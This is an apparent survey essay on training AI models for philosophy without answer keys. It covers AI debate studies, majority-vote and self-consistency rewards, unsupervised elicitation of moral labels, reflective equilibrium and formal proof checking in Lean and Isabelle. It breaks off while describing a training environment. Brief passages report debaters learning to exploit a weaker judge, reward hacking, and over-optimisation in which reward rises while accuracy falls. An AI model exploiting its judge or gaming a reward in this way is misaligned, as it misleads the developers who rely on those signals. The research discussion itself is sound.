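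*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known developments in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, a setup researchers call consultancy.

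| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, by weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but they still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may be due to chance. When people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

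Panels of AI judges did no better, even with more members, which counts against using a ladder of AI graders. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. On panels of varied judges, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often. This suggests that a ladder would gain more from different graders than from extra copies of the same one.

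Elasky and colleagues ran a different kind of debate, in which one model solves a problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

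In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

This result may not carry over to philosophy. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. A counterexample to a moral principle helps only if the judge has a reliable verdict on the case, and people may respond by defending the principle. Rebuttals made no difference in programming, but they might matter a great deal in philosophy. Developers would also find it hard to tell whether the critic judges philosophy better than the judge does, since Elasky and colleagues needed an answer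 key to make that comparison for programs.

Both experiments needed questions with known answers to measure whether debate made judges more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to philosophy by using disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate made people more accurate than consultancy did, even when they began with strong opinions. But these were factual claims that evidence could settle, and the paper left more subjective judgments for future research.

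An earlier paper led by Carro, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), did use subjective questions. If the finding in its title extends to philosophy, the judge of a philosophical debate could end up learning what the model already believed. For example, if two copies of a model that leans towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem debated it, the copy defending one-boxing would tend to argue more persuasively whether or not one-boxing is rational.

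Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. Carro and colleagues mention one 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another, training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

### A model that learned from its own judgments of stories

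Motwani and colleagues tried to use the gap between recognising good work and producing it to train models on tasks that have no verifier. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model. The model in training, usually Qwen3-4B, writes eight stories for the same prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

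Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. Motwani and colleagues chose this pace after training models on single criteria. The models' stories improved overall for about 100 steps and then got worse, even though they kept improving on the rewarded criterion.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. The trained model also won 40% of its comparisons with a model twice its size, up from 12% before training. Adding the criteria in random orders worked at least as well as adding them in a carefully planned sequence.

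The method also raised scores for answers to health questions by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. But the AI judges did not always agree about the stories. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons, but when it marked stories against a rubric, it gave the trained model's a slightly lower average score than the original model's.

These results are good evidence that training with a judge can make a model write better fiction than the judge does. The judge was a copy of the original model and never improved, yet people preferred the trained model's writing. The first step of the escalating ladder requires this kind of improvement over the judge. Motwani and colleagues did not then use the trained model as the judge for another round of training, so the experiment does not test the later steps.

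None of the tasks was philosophical. The health criteria came closest, since they included expressing appropriate uncertainty and considering several explanations before settling on one. A good philosophy essay should do both. Short stories, like philosophy, have no answer key, but for one story to be better than another mostly means that skilled readers consistently prefer it. But skilled readers can prefer the worse of two arguments, as Malebranche's readers may have done when he told them that dogs feel no pain.

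## Self-consistency as a reward

Developers can also reward a model for giving consistent answers, without using readers or judges. This *self-consistency reward* costs little and needs no outside labels, so developers can use it even on questions that nobody can mark. But consistent answers can still be wrong, so the reward's value depends on the answers the model tended to give before training.

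### Voting on the answer

The simplest version replaces the answer key with a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model practises on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program reads the final result of each answer and finds the most common one.
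3. Answers with that result get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, updates the model on 32 of the answers.

If $y$ is an answer and $y^*$ is the winner of the vote, the model learns to maximise the average of

$$r(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the same result as } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training with this reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. Its majority votes also became more accurate. After training, its individual answers were, on average, more accurate than its majority votes had been at the start, so it had learned more than to give its usual answer every time.

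Early in training, the answer that won the vote matched the key on only 37% of the AIME problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what the key would have given. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose eight answers to a problem are 204, 204, 17, 90, 311, 512, 640 and 73, and the right answer is 73. 204 wins the vote, so the two 204s wrongly get 1 and the 73 wrongly gets 0. The other five answers are wrong and correctly get 0.

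However, lucky hits help less than you might expect from the 92% figure. GRPO would give each answer of 204 an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer −0.58, so training would still push the model towards 204 and away from 73.

A yes-or-no question has no lucky hits, because a wrong vote rewards every wrong answer and withholds the reward from every right one. Multiple-choice questions lie in between, which may partly explain why the method had little effect on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Across six models, scores there changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, compared with gains of 7 to 40 points on a set of ordinary mathematics problems. No two philosophical essays are the same, so they would have to be turned into something like multiple choice before a program could count votes on them.

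### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, and its answers are independent. The chance that most of nine answers are right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is about 73%, and for $p = 0.4$ it is about 27%. Taking more answers pushes the two cases further apart:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 9 right | Majority of 25 right | Majority of 101 right |
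|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 15% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways the vote can fail. The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the model's usual answer, and more samples fix this. The model's usual answer may also be wrong, in which case more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, which limits the damage from unlucky samples. It can't help with a decisive wrong majority, which generally can't be distinguished from a decisive right one without outside labels.

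Training then reinforces the majority answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealised version of the process, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer that starts with 60% of the votes goes from odds of 1.5 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1 in three rounds, or 92% of the votes. In the limit, the model gives that answer every time. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and none remain at that point, so further training on the question will not correct a mistake.

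A rising average can hide this. A model that is right 60% of the time on seven questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other three has an average accuracy of 54%. After complete sharpening, it is always right on the seven, and its average rises to 70%, even though it now always gets the other three wrong.

For example, a model that reproduced the 52 to 32 split in the PhilPapers survey in favour of the mind being physical would answer "physical" about 62% of the time. Majority voting would raise that to nearly 100% without adding any argument for the view. It would do the same for the opposite view if the model had been trained on texts that favoured it.

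### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. At first it did as well as a model trained with the real answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. They tried five rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence, and varied the training settings for each. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and the most stable settings they found lasted about 1,000 steps. A reward for assigning high probability to the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewards for low uncertainty at each token produced repetition.

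They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. On 22 of them, training only made the model's usual answer more likely. The usual answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training can avoid collapse when the set of problems is small. It stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved its scores on other mathematics tests. This result is a reason not to treat a higher score as evidence that the majority answers used in training were right.

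*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward, wins more votes in the next round and then earns more reward. The paper shows that checking answers with an outside tool can correct this. In mathematics the tool might be a program that redoes a calculation, but no comparable tool can check whether the mind is physical.

### Searching for labels that fit together

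Voting treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole set of claims as true or false and look for the labelling that hangs together best. Their score for a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions. The first part is high when the model could have guessed each label from the others. Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so a program searches:

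1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best one.
4. It accepts the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it accepts the change only sometimes, and less often as the search continues.

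Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

Contradictions count for little in this score. Wen and colleagues usually began with $\alpha = 50$, where a contradictory pair lowers the score by at most 2 points. A drop in a single label's probability from 90% to 86% lowers it by 2.3. The search therefore needs a separate step to repair contradictions. The consistency rules are also very simple, such as "two different answers to one sum cannot both be correct". Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to the first part of the score, which rewards labels that follow a single pattern.

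The method did very well. The table compares models trained on the method's labels with models trained on labels from people or an answer key.

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
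| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method can draw out an ability that a human grader doesn't have. No method that relied on the grader's own labels did this in this experiment.

Rewarding self-consistency cannot give a model a standard it lacks. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and asked the model to choose the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested that preference.

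*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and argues that maximising it amounts to preferring the simplest account, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. On this theory the process is only partly unsupervised, because the pretrained model learned from text that people wrote, and the most coherent labels are the ones that would least surprise someone who had read all of that text.

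### Trying the search on moral questions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the same search to everyday moral claims. One example is "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", with the claim that this was clearly wrong. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of their four models:

| Kind of question | Asked directly | After the search |
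|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and fairness | about 58% | about 80% |
| Which of two events is more pleasant (the "utilitarian" part) | 52% | 60% |

On a separate collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, the search reached at least 81% with every model. It also cut the rate at which models denied basic rights to particular groups, from 12% to 4%. Training on the model's own labels generally did about as well as training on human labels.

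These percentages measure agreement with the people who labelled the data. For the main test, those were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the test excluded items on which they disagreed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pretrained models have absorbed much ordinary moral opinion, and that the search can extract it without labelled examples. It doesn't show how the search would handle a question like the promise to the dead friend, which the test would probably have excluded.

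Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used less tidy data. Instead of the full search, they tested a similar method that takes less computation, along with several methods that look for a direction in the model's internal activity separating true claims from false ones. When they mixed school mathematics with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives, every method was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics, whereas a sensible method would have given the political claims middling scores.

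They also tested the methods on the factual accuracy of statements by public figures. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because that pattern was more conspicuous. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten points.

A search for the pattern that best organises a set of moral claims could fail in the same way. The most obvious pattern might be which political party would endorse each claim, or how educated each one sounds.

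### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignore the answer altogether and reward the way the reasoning is organised. They mention philosophical inquiry as an area that lacks reliable rewards. Their program works on the text a model writes before it answers:

1. It splits the reasoning into steps.
2. It groups steps that do similar work, such as planning, calculating or checking.
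3. It draws a network in which each group is a point, and joins two points if the model ever went directly from one kind of step to the other.
4. It scores the network.

The score is

$$SR = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1 + L}$$

where $C$ measures how often the neighbours of a point are also joined to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links between two points. Suppose a model plans, calculates, checks and stops. Its network is a chain of three points, so $C$ is 0, $L$ is 4/3, and the score is 0.43. If the model goes back to its plan after checking, the chain becomes a triangle. Then $C$ and $L$ are both 1, and the score is a perfect 1.

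Training with the structure reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.91 to 40.26 on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users. Training on people's preferences raised it only to 30.34. In mathematics, the structure reward did about as well as training with the answer key. The reward score also seems to track correctness to some extent. When Wang, Li and colleagues took 256 attempts by the untrained model at each problem in a competition and kept the one with the highest reward score, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 23% for a random attempt.

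The WildBench gain depends on the judge. It was 10.4 points with GPT-4o, but 4.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4 with Claude 5 Sonnet, both newer models, although the scales are not strictly comparable. The gain also depends on the task. Coding requests gained 15 points, while the tasks closest to philosophy gained least, with 6 points for creative writing and 5 for requests for information or advice.

An essay could earn a perfect score and still be terrible philosophy. It might state that animals cannot suffer because they have never sinned, illustrate this with a dog, defend it against a critic and return to the original statement. Its network would be a well-connected loop. The reward probably helps in mathematics because a model that goes back to check its plan catches mistakes, but in philosophy going back helps only if the model can tell that something is wrong.

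### Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

Philosophers have their own method for making beliefs fit together. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from considered judgments, the ones people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, until nothing needs revising. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*.

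He did not say how much a neat principle should count against a stubborn judgment. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, proposed a formula. An agent has a set of commitments and a theory, which is a small set of principles. The standard version of the model gives each pair the score

$$Z = 0.35\,A + 0.55\,S + 0.10\,F$$

- $A$, account, is high when the theory implies the agent's commitments and little else.
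- $S$, systematicity, is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- $F$, faithfulness, is high when the agent's original commitments have survived.

The agent starts with its original commitments and picks the theory that does best on account and systematicity. It then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that do best on account and faithfulness. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

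Each term is 1 minus the square of a shortfall, so we can calculate exactly how much giving up a judgment lowers the score. Suppose a topic consists of seven statements, and the agent begins with a judgment on each. Reversing two judgments lowers the score by 0.10 × (2/7)², or 0.008, and reversing three lowers it by 0.018. Adding a second principle to a theory that settles all seven statements lowers it by 0.55 × (1/7)², or 0.011. If everything else fits, the agent should reverse two judgments, but not three, to avoid adding a second principle.

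Much of the disagreement in ethics is about how many judgments to give up for a simpler theory. Utilitarians will reverse many judgments to keep a single principle, while their opponents would rather accept several principles and keep the judgments. The formula makes this trade-off explicit but doesn't justify choosing 0.55 and 0.10 over the reverse.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun ran their model on small artificial sets of statements. They found that the procedure works and that adjusting theory and commitments to each other can improve the commitments, for instance by making a contradictory starting position consistent. But the statements were only numbered placeholders with logical relations between them, so the commitments could fit together better but had no facts to be more accurate about. The process can also stop short of the best score, because each step adjusts either the theory or the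 commitments while holding the other fixed.

Wen and colleagues' search looks a lot like this without the third term. Like account and systematicity, it favours labels that follow one pattern, but nothing ties the result to the random labels it began with. Even when they made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. The search relies on the model's pretraining where Rawls relies on considered judgments.

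### The trolley and the transplant

Here are three claims that many people find plausible:

1. You may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
2. A surgeon may not kill a patient whose organs would save five others.
3. If killing one to save five is permissible in one case, it is permissible in all.

Claims 1 and 3 together imply that the surgeon may kill the patient, which contradicts claim 2. Dropping any one of the three restores consistency.

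| Drop | The view that remains | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Killing one to save five is never permissible | You have to let the trolley kill five people |
| Claim 2 | Killing one to save five is always permissible | The surgeon may kill the patient |
| Claim 3 | It depends on the case | You owe an explanation of the difference |

A reward for consistency gives the three views the same score. They also score the same on faithfulness, because each requires reversing one judgment in three and gets 1 − (1/3)², or 0.89. Systematicity may count against the third view if explaining the difference takes an extra principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, but the dispute is partly about whether morality is simple enough to do without such a principle.

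Voting can also reward a contradiction, which is worse than failing to choose. Suppose a model writes nine essays, three defending each of the three views. Each claim has the support of six essays, so a program that counts votes on each claim separately will reward all three claims. Training would then push the model towards a position that contradicts itself, even though each of its essays was consistent. Philosophers who study group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on whole views avoids the contradiction but produces a three-way tie.

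Wen and colleagues' check for contradictions would also miss the problem, because it compares labels two at a time and any two of these claims are compatible. A proof checker could detect the conflict once somebody had translated the claims into logic, but it would not show which claim to drop.

### Coherent and false

The standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that a set of beliefs can be fully coherent and still false. Richard Brandt made this objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), arguing that if we have no reason to believe our starting convictions, making them coherent doesn't give us one. Malebranche's belief that animals feel nothing fitted his theology, his physics and his practice, so he could have reached equilibrium without ever doubting it.

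One reply is that considered judgments start with some credibility of their own, because people make them in conditions that favour good judgment. We trust a witness who was sober and had a clear view for a similar reason. If considered judgments do have this initial credibility, coherence can add to it, because many independent and fairly reliable judgments are unlikely to fit one simple theory by accident.

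This is the same arithmetic as voting, and it has the same weakness. Agreement is encouraging if the judgments are each right 60% of the time and worrying if they are each right 40% of the time, and we can't tell from the agreement which case we have. It is also doubtful that the judgments are independent. Malebranche's beliefs about dogs, sin and divine justice, for example, all came from the same few books and teachers.

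Norman Daniels gave a second reply in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). A narrow equilibrium covers only moral judgments and principles, while a wide one must also fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality does for a society. These theories need support that is independent of the judgments they are meant to test. Malebranche's position fails this test because it conflicts with studies of nerves and behaviour that nobody designed to settle whether animals matter.

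Background theories help less with the trolley and the transplant. In the experiments on order effects, verdicts on switching the track were less stable than verdicts on the push. If killing a patient for organs is like the push, that is some reason to hold claim 1 less firmly than claim 2, but a weak one, because a stable judgment can still be wrong.

Wide equilibrium is harder for a language model to achieve than it looks. The model's moral judgments and background theories come from the same training text, so their agreement may only reflect who wrote that text. Developers could ask for more than agreement, for instance by requiring a model to support a background theory with evidence other than the moral judgment in dispute.

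### What consistency can train

Consistency is most useful for finding errors, as it is for human philosophers. A program can ask a model about the surgeon case in hundreds of wordings overnight and flag contradictory answers. Rewarding the model for giving the same answer each time would remove its sensitivity to wording, a fault that professional philosophers still have after decades of training.

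The reward needs safeguards because the easiest way for a model to avoid contradicting itself is to say very little. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with helpful replies, removing the check for contradictions almost always led the search to give every item the same label. In the Google DeepMind experiment on moral dilemmas, a model's verdicts became steadier but no better. It may be safer to use contradictions to identify where the model has to think again, and to use some other signal to evaluate its new answers.

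The more ambitious use of self-consistency is to draw out what a model has already learned. The case for it rests on results like the one with the blog posts, where the model had learned something that people could not have taught it. If the pretrained model already contains good philosophical judgment, a search for coherent labels might find it even though no panel of graders could.

The results on common misconceptions are encouraging, because the search mostly found the true answers rather than the popular wrong ones. But the training text also contains many corrections of popular mistakes, written by people who had checked. It has no agreed correction on whether the mind is physical or which of the three claims to drop, and able writers defend every side. Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail unnoticed where labels do not exist. A model trained this way would give a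 confident, consistent answer about the surgeon whether the search had found moral insight or just the most familiar opinion.

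## Formal proof as a reward for parts of philosophy

A proof checker can test whether an argument about what the surgeon should do is valid, but it cannot decide what the surgeon should do. Programs such as Lean and Isabelle take premises, a conclusion and a proof, all written in a formal language, and check every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. The premises may still be false. For example, Malebranche's argument that dogs feel no pain would pass if someone wrote out all its theological premises.

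Isabelle also comes with tools for people who don't have a proof yet. Sledgehammer passes the problem to automatic theorem provers, and Nitpick looks for a countermodel, a small imaginary world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A single countermodel shows that an argument is invalid. Nitpick can also look for a world where all the premises are true. Finding one shows that the premises don't contradict one another.

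### Gödel's proof of God

The Stanford project behind the website *Computational Metaphysics* takes up Leibniz's hope of settling disputes by calculation. In early work, Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta gave a theorem prover the axioms of Zalta's theory of abstract objects. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) reports that this produced proofs of theorems about possible worlds and revealed an error in a "theorem" about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left to readers as an exercise. Zalta and Paul Oppenheimer later tried their own reconstruction of Anselm's argument for God's existence and discovered that one of its three premises was enough to prove the conclusion.

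That prover could not easily handle claims about properties of properties, or about what is possible and necessary. Christoph Benzmüller and others got round this by translating such claims into the richer logic that Isabelle uses. A proposition $p$ becomes a function that is true at some possible worlds and false at others, and "necessarily $p$" becomes

$$(\Box p)(w) = \text{for every world } v \text{ that is possible from } w,\; p(v)$$

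Kurt Gödel's argument for God's existence was the best-known test. Its basic idea is a *positive* property, roughly one that a perfect being would have. A Godlike being has every positive property, and one of them is necessary existence. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, describe how the prover Leo-II showed in 2013 that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript contradict one another, which nobody had noticed in the four decades since it appeared. The contradiction arises like this:

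1. Gödel defines an essence of a thing as a property that entails all the thing's properties.
2. Nothing can fail to be identical to itself. The property of being non-self-identical therefore has no instances, so it trivially entails every property and is an essence of everything.
3. A thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. By step 2, nothing can exist necessarily.
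4. But the axioms make necessary existence positive, and they imply that something could have any given positive property.

Leo-II found the impossible property by blind guessing, and the researchers needed a long time to understand its refutation. The logician Dana Scott had already repaired the argument, apparently without anyone realising how much this mattered. When he copied out Gödel's notes, he added the requirement that a thing must have its own essence, which blocks step 2.

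Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that whatever is true is necessarily true. If it is raining, for example, it could not have been dry. Jordan Howard Sobel had found this "modal collapse" by hand, and the provers quickly confirmed it. Two later philosophers, C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting, changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and Isabelle confirmed that both changes avoid it. A drawback of Anderson's version is that it allows several Godlike beings.

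The collapse was still causing disagreement in 2026, when Odifreddi and Gomes claimed that it affects any argument in which the positive properties form an "ultrafilter" generated by God. In an ultrafilter, either a property or its opposite is positive, but never both, and whatever follows from positive properties is positive too. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) refuted the claim with a model of two possible worlds and one being. The positive properties in each world are the ones the being has there, so the ultrafilter conditions hold. If it rains only in the second world, then rain is true there without being necessary, so there is no collapse.

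Benzmüller showed that Gödel's further axiom, that a positive property is positive in every possible world, causes the collapse. People can still disagree about whether this axiom belongs to the ultrafilter idea, and a countermodel can't settle that. Anthropic's Claude helped with the formal proofs for this paper and for *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), in which Isabelle and Lean each check every theorem about Gödel's argument.

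### A paradox that came back

In Zalta's theory, an object can have a property in two ways. Sherlock Holmes *encodes* being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but he doesn't *exemplify* it, because he never existed. For any set of properties, the theory includes an abstract object that encodes exactly those properties.

This can lead to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and take the object that encodes only K. If the object exemplifies K, it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify. That property must be K, so the object doesn't exemplify K. If the object doesn't exemplify K, it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

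Zalta knew about this paradox and had excluded properties like K from the theory. But when Daniel Kirchner put the theory into Isabelle, he found that they could get back in through phrases of the form "the object such that ...", which the rule did not cover. In *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) present this as a new and important paradox. They now allow such expressions but no longer assume that every one stands for a property. The philosophers chose this repair themselves after the work in Isabelle had exposed the problem.

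### Spinoza, Kant and voting

Spinoza claimed that two substances cannot share an attribute, such as thought. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that the argument shows at most that they cannot share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied that the full claim follows from the principle that every fact has a sufficient reason, which he thinks Spinoza relied on throughout. In *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), Nakamura wrote out Spinoza's axioms as Bennett reads them, together with one version of Della Rocca's principle. Nakamura proved Bennett's weaker conclusion in six lines, and built a four-element countermodel to the stronger one, in which all the axioms hold but two different substances share an attribute.

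One substance could have both thought and extension, while another has only thought. The difference in extension is a sufficient reason for there being two substances, even though both have thought. Della Rocca can answer that Spinoza held a stronger principle, and Nakamura leaves this open.

Kant's formula of universal law prohibits acting on a principle that you could not want everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalizes a version of it in Isabelle, treating a principle as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. This version prohibits any principle that would no longer achieve its goal if everybody adopted it. Singh found that the formula leads to a contradiction unless it excludes principles like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The literature on Kant had not discussed this condition.

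With some further assumptions, Isabelle proved that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. Much of this result comes from the definitions, under which a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it and a joke does not need to be believed. Singh also assumes that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. The formula also permits "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", because hardly anyone else would be in those circumstances. Singh accepts that somebody has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant before the program can give a sensible answer.

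The method suits voting theory especially well because many of the field's main results are already theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that combines people's rankings into a group ranking and meets a few mild conditions lets one person dictate the result. Tobias Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, checked two proofs of this theorem in Isabelle and found gaps in the published literature. Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used a program to search combinations of 20 principles for ranking sets of options and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

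In decision theory, Isabelle users have checked a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if to maximise expected utility (the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem). The proof does not settle whether a rational person must satisfy the axioms. A checker would also pass the usual arguments on both sides of Newcomb's problem, because one starts from average winnings and the other from the fact that the money is already in the box.

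### The mere addition paradox in Lean

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations. The numbers here are only for illustration.

| Population | People and their well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 40 | 140,000 | 70 |
| B | 2,000 at 75 | 150,000 | 75 |

Everyone in all three has a life worth living. Write $X \ge Y$ for "X is at least as good as Y", and $X > Y$ for "$X \ge Y$ and not $Y \ge X$". Many people find each of these claims plausible:

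- **P0:** $A > B$. Otherwise, repeating the argument would lead to the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than A, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.
- **P1:** $A^+ \ge A$. Adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **P2:** $B > A^+$. B has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.
- **T:** If $X \ge Y$ and $Y \ge Z$, then $X \ge Z$ (transitivity).

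P2 gives $B \ge A^+$ and P1 gives $A^+ \ge A$, so by T, $B \ge A$. But P0 says that B is not at least as good as A. In Lean, the whole argument looks like this:

```lean
theorem mere_addition {Population : Type}
    (atLeast : Population → Population → Prop)
    (A Aplus B : Population)
    (P0 : atLeast A B ∧ ¬ atLeast B A)
    (P1 : atLeast Aplus A)
    (P2 : atLeast B Aplus ∧ ¬ atLeast Aplus B)
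    (T : ∀ x y z, atLeast x y → atLeast y z → atLeast x z) :
    False :=
  P0.2 (T B Aplus A P2.1 P1)
```

The last line is the proof, and `False` means that the premises contradict one another. The proof uses only the first half of P2, so saying that B and A+ are equally good does not avoid the contradiction.

The proof does not show which premise is false. Someone who judges populations by their total well-being ranks them B, A+, A and gives up P0. Someone who judges by average well-being ranks them A, B, A+ and gives up P1. Someone who cares most about the best-off might rank them A+, A, B and give up P2. Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity. A model finder could confirm that each of these four positions is consistent.

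Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to look for a milder solution. They tried weakening transitivity so that it applies only to "strictly better than". This helps in their version because they apply the weaker condition to possible worlds and define the ranking of populations in terms of what would be permissible in the best of those worlds. It wouldn't help in the Lean version above, where $A > B$ and $B > A^+$ would still give $A > A^+$, which contradicts P1.

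Even then, whether the paradox has this solution depends on how somebody translates "better" and "best". The solution works if "best" means at least as good as every alternative. If a world counts as best whenever no alternative is better, the contradiction returns, unless there are infinitely many possible worlds. Isabelle checked these results for small numbers of worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand.

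### Building a training task

An environment for training a model on philosophical arguments might work as follows:

1. The model reads an argument from a book or article and translates its premises and conclusion into Lean.
2. The program locks the translation, so that the model cannot change it later.
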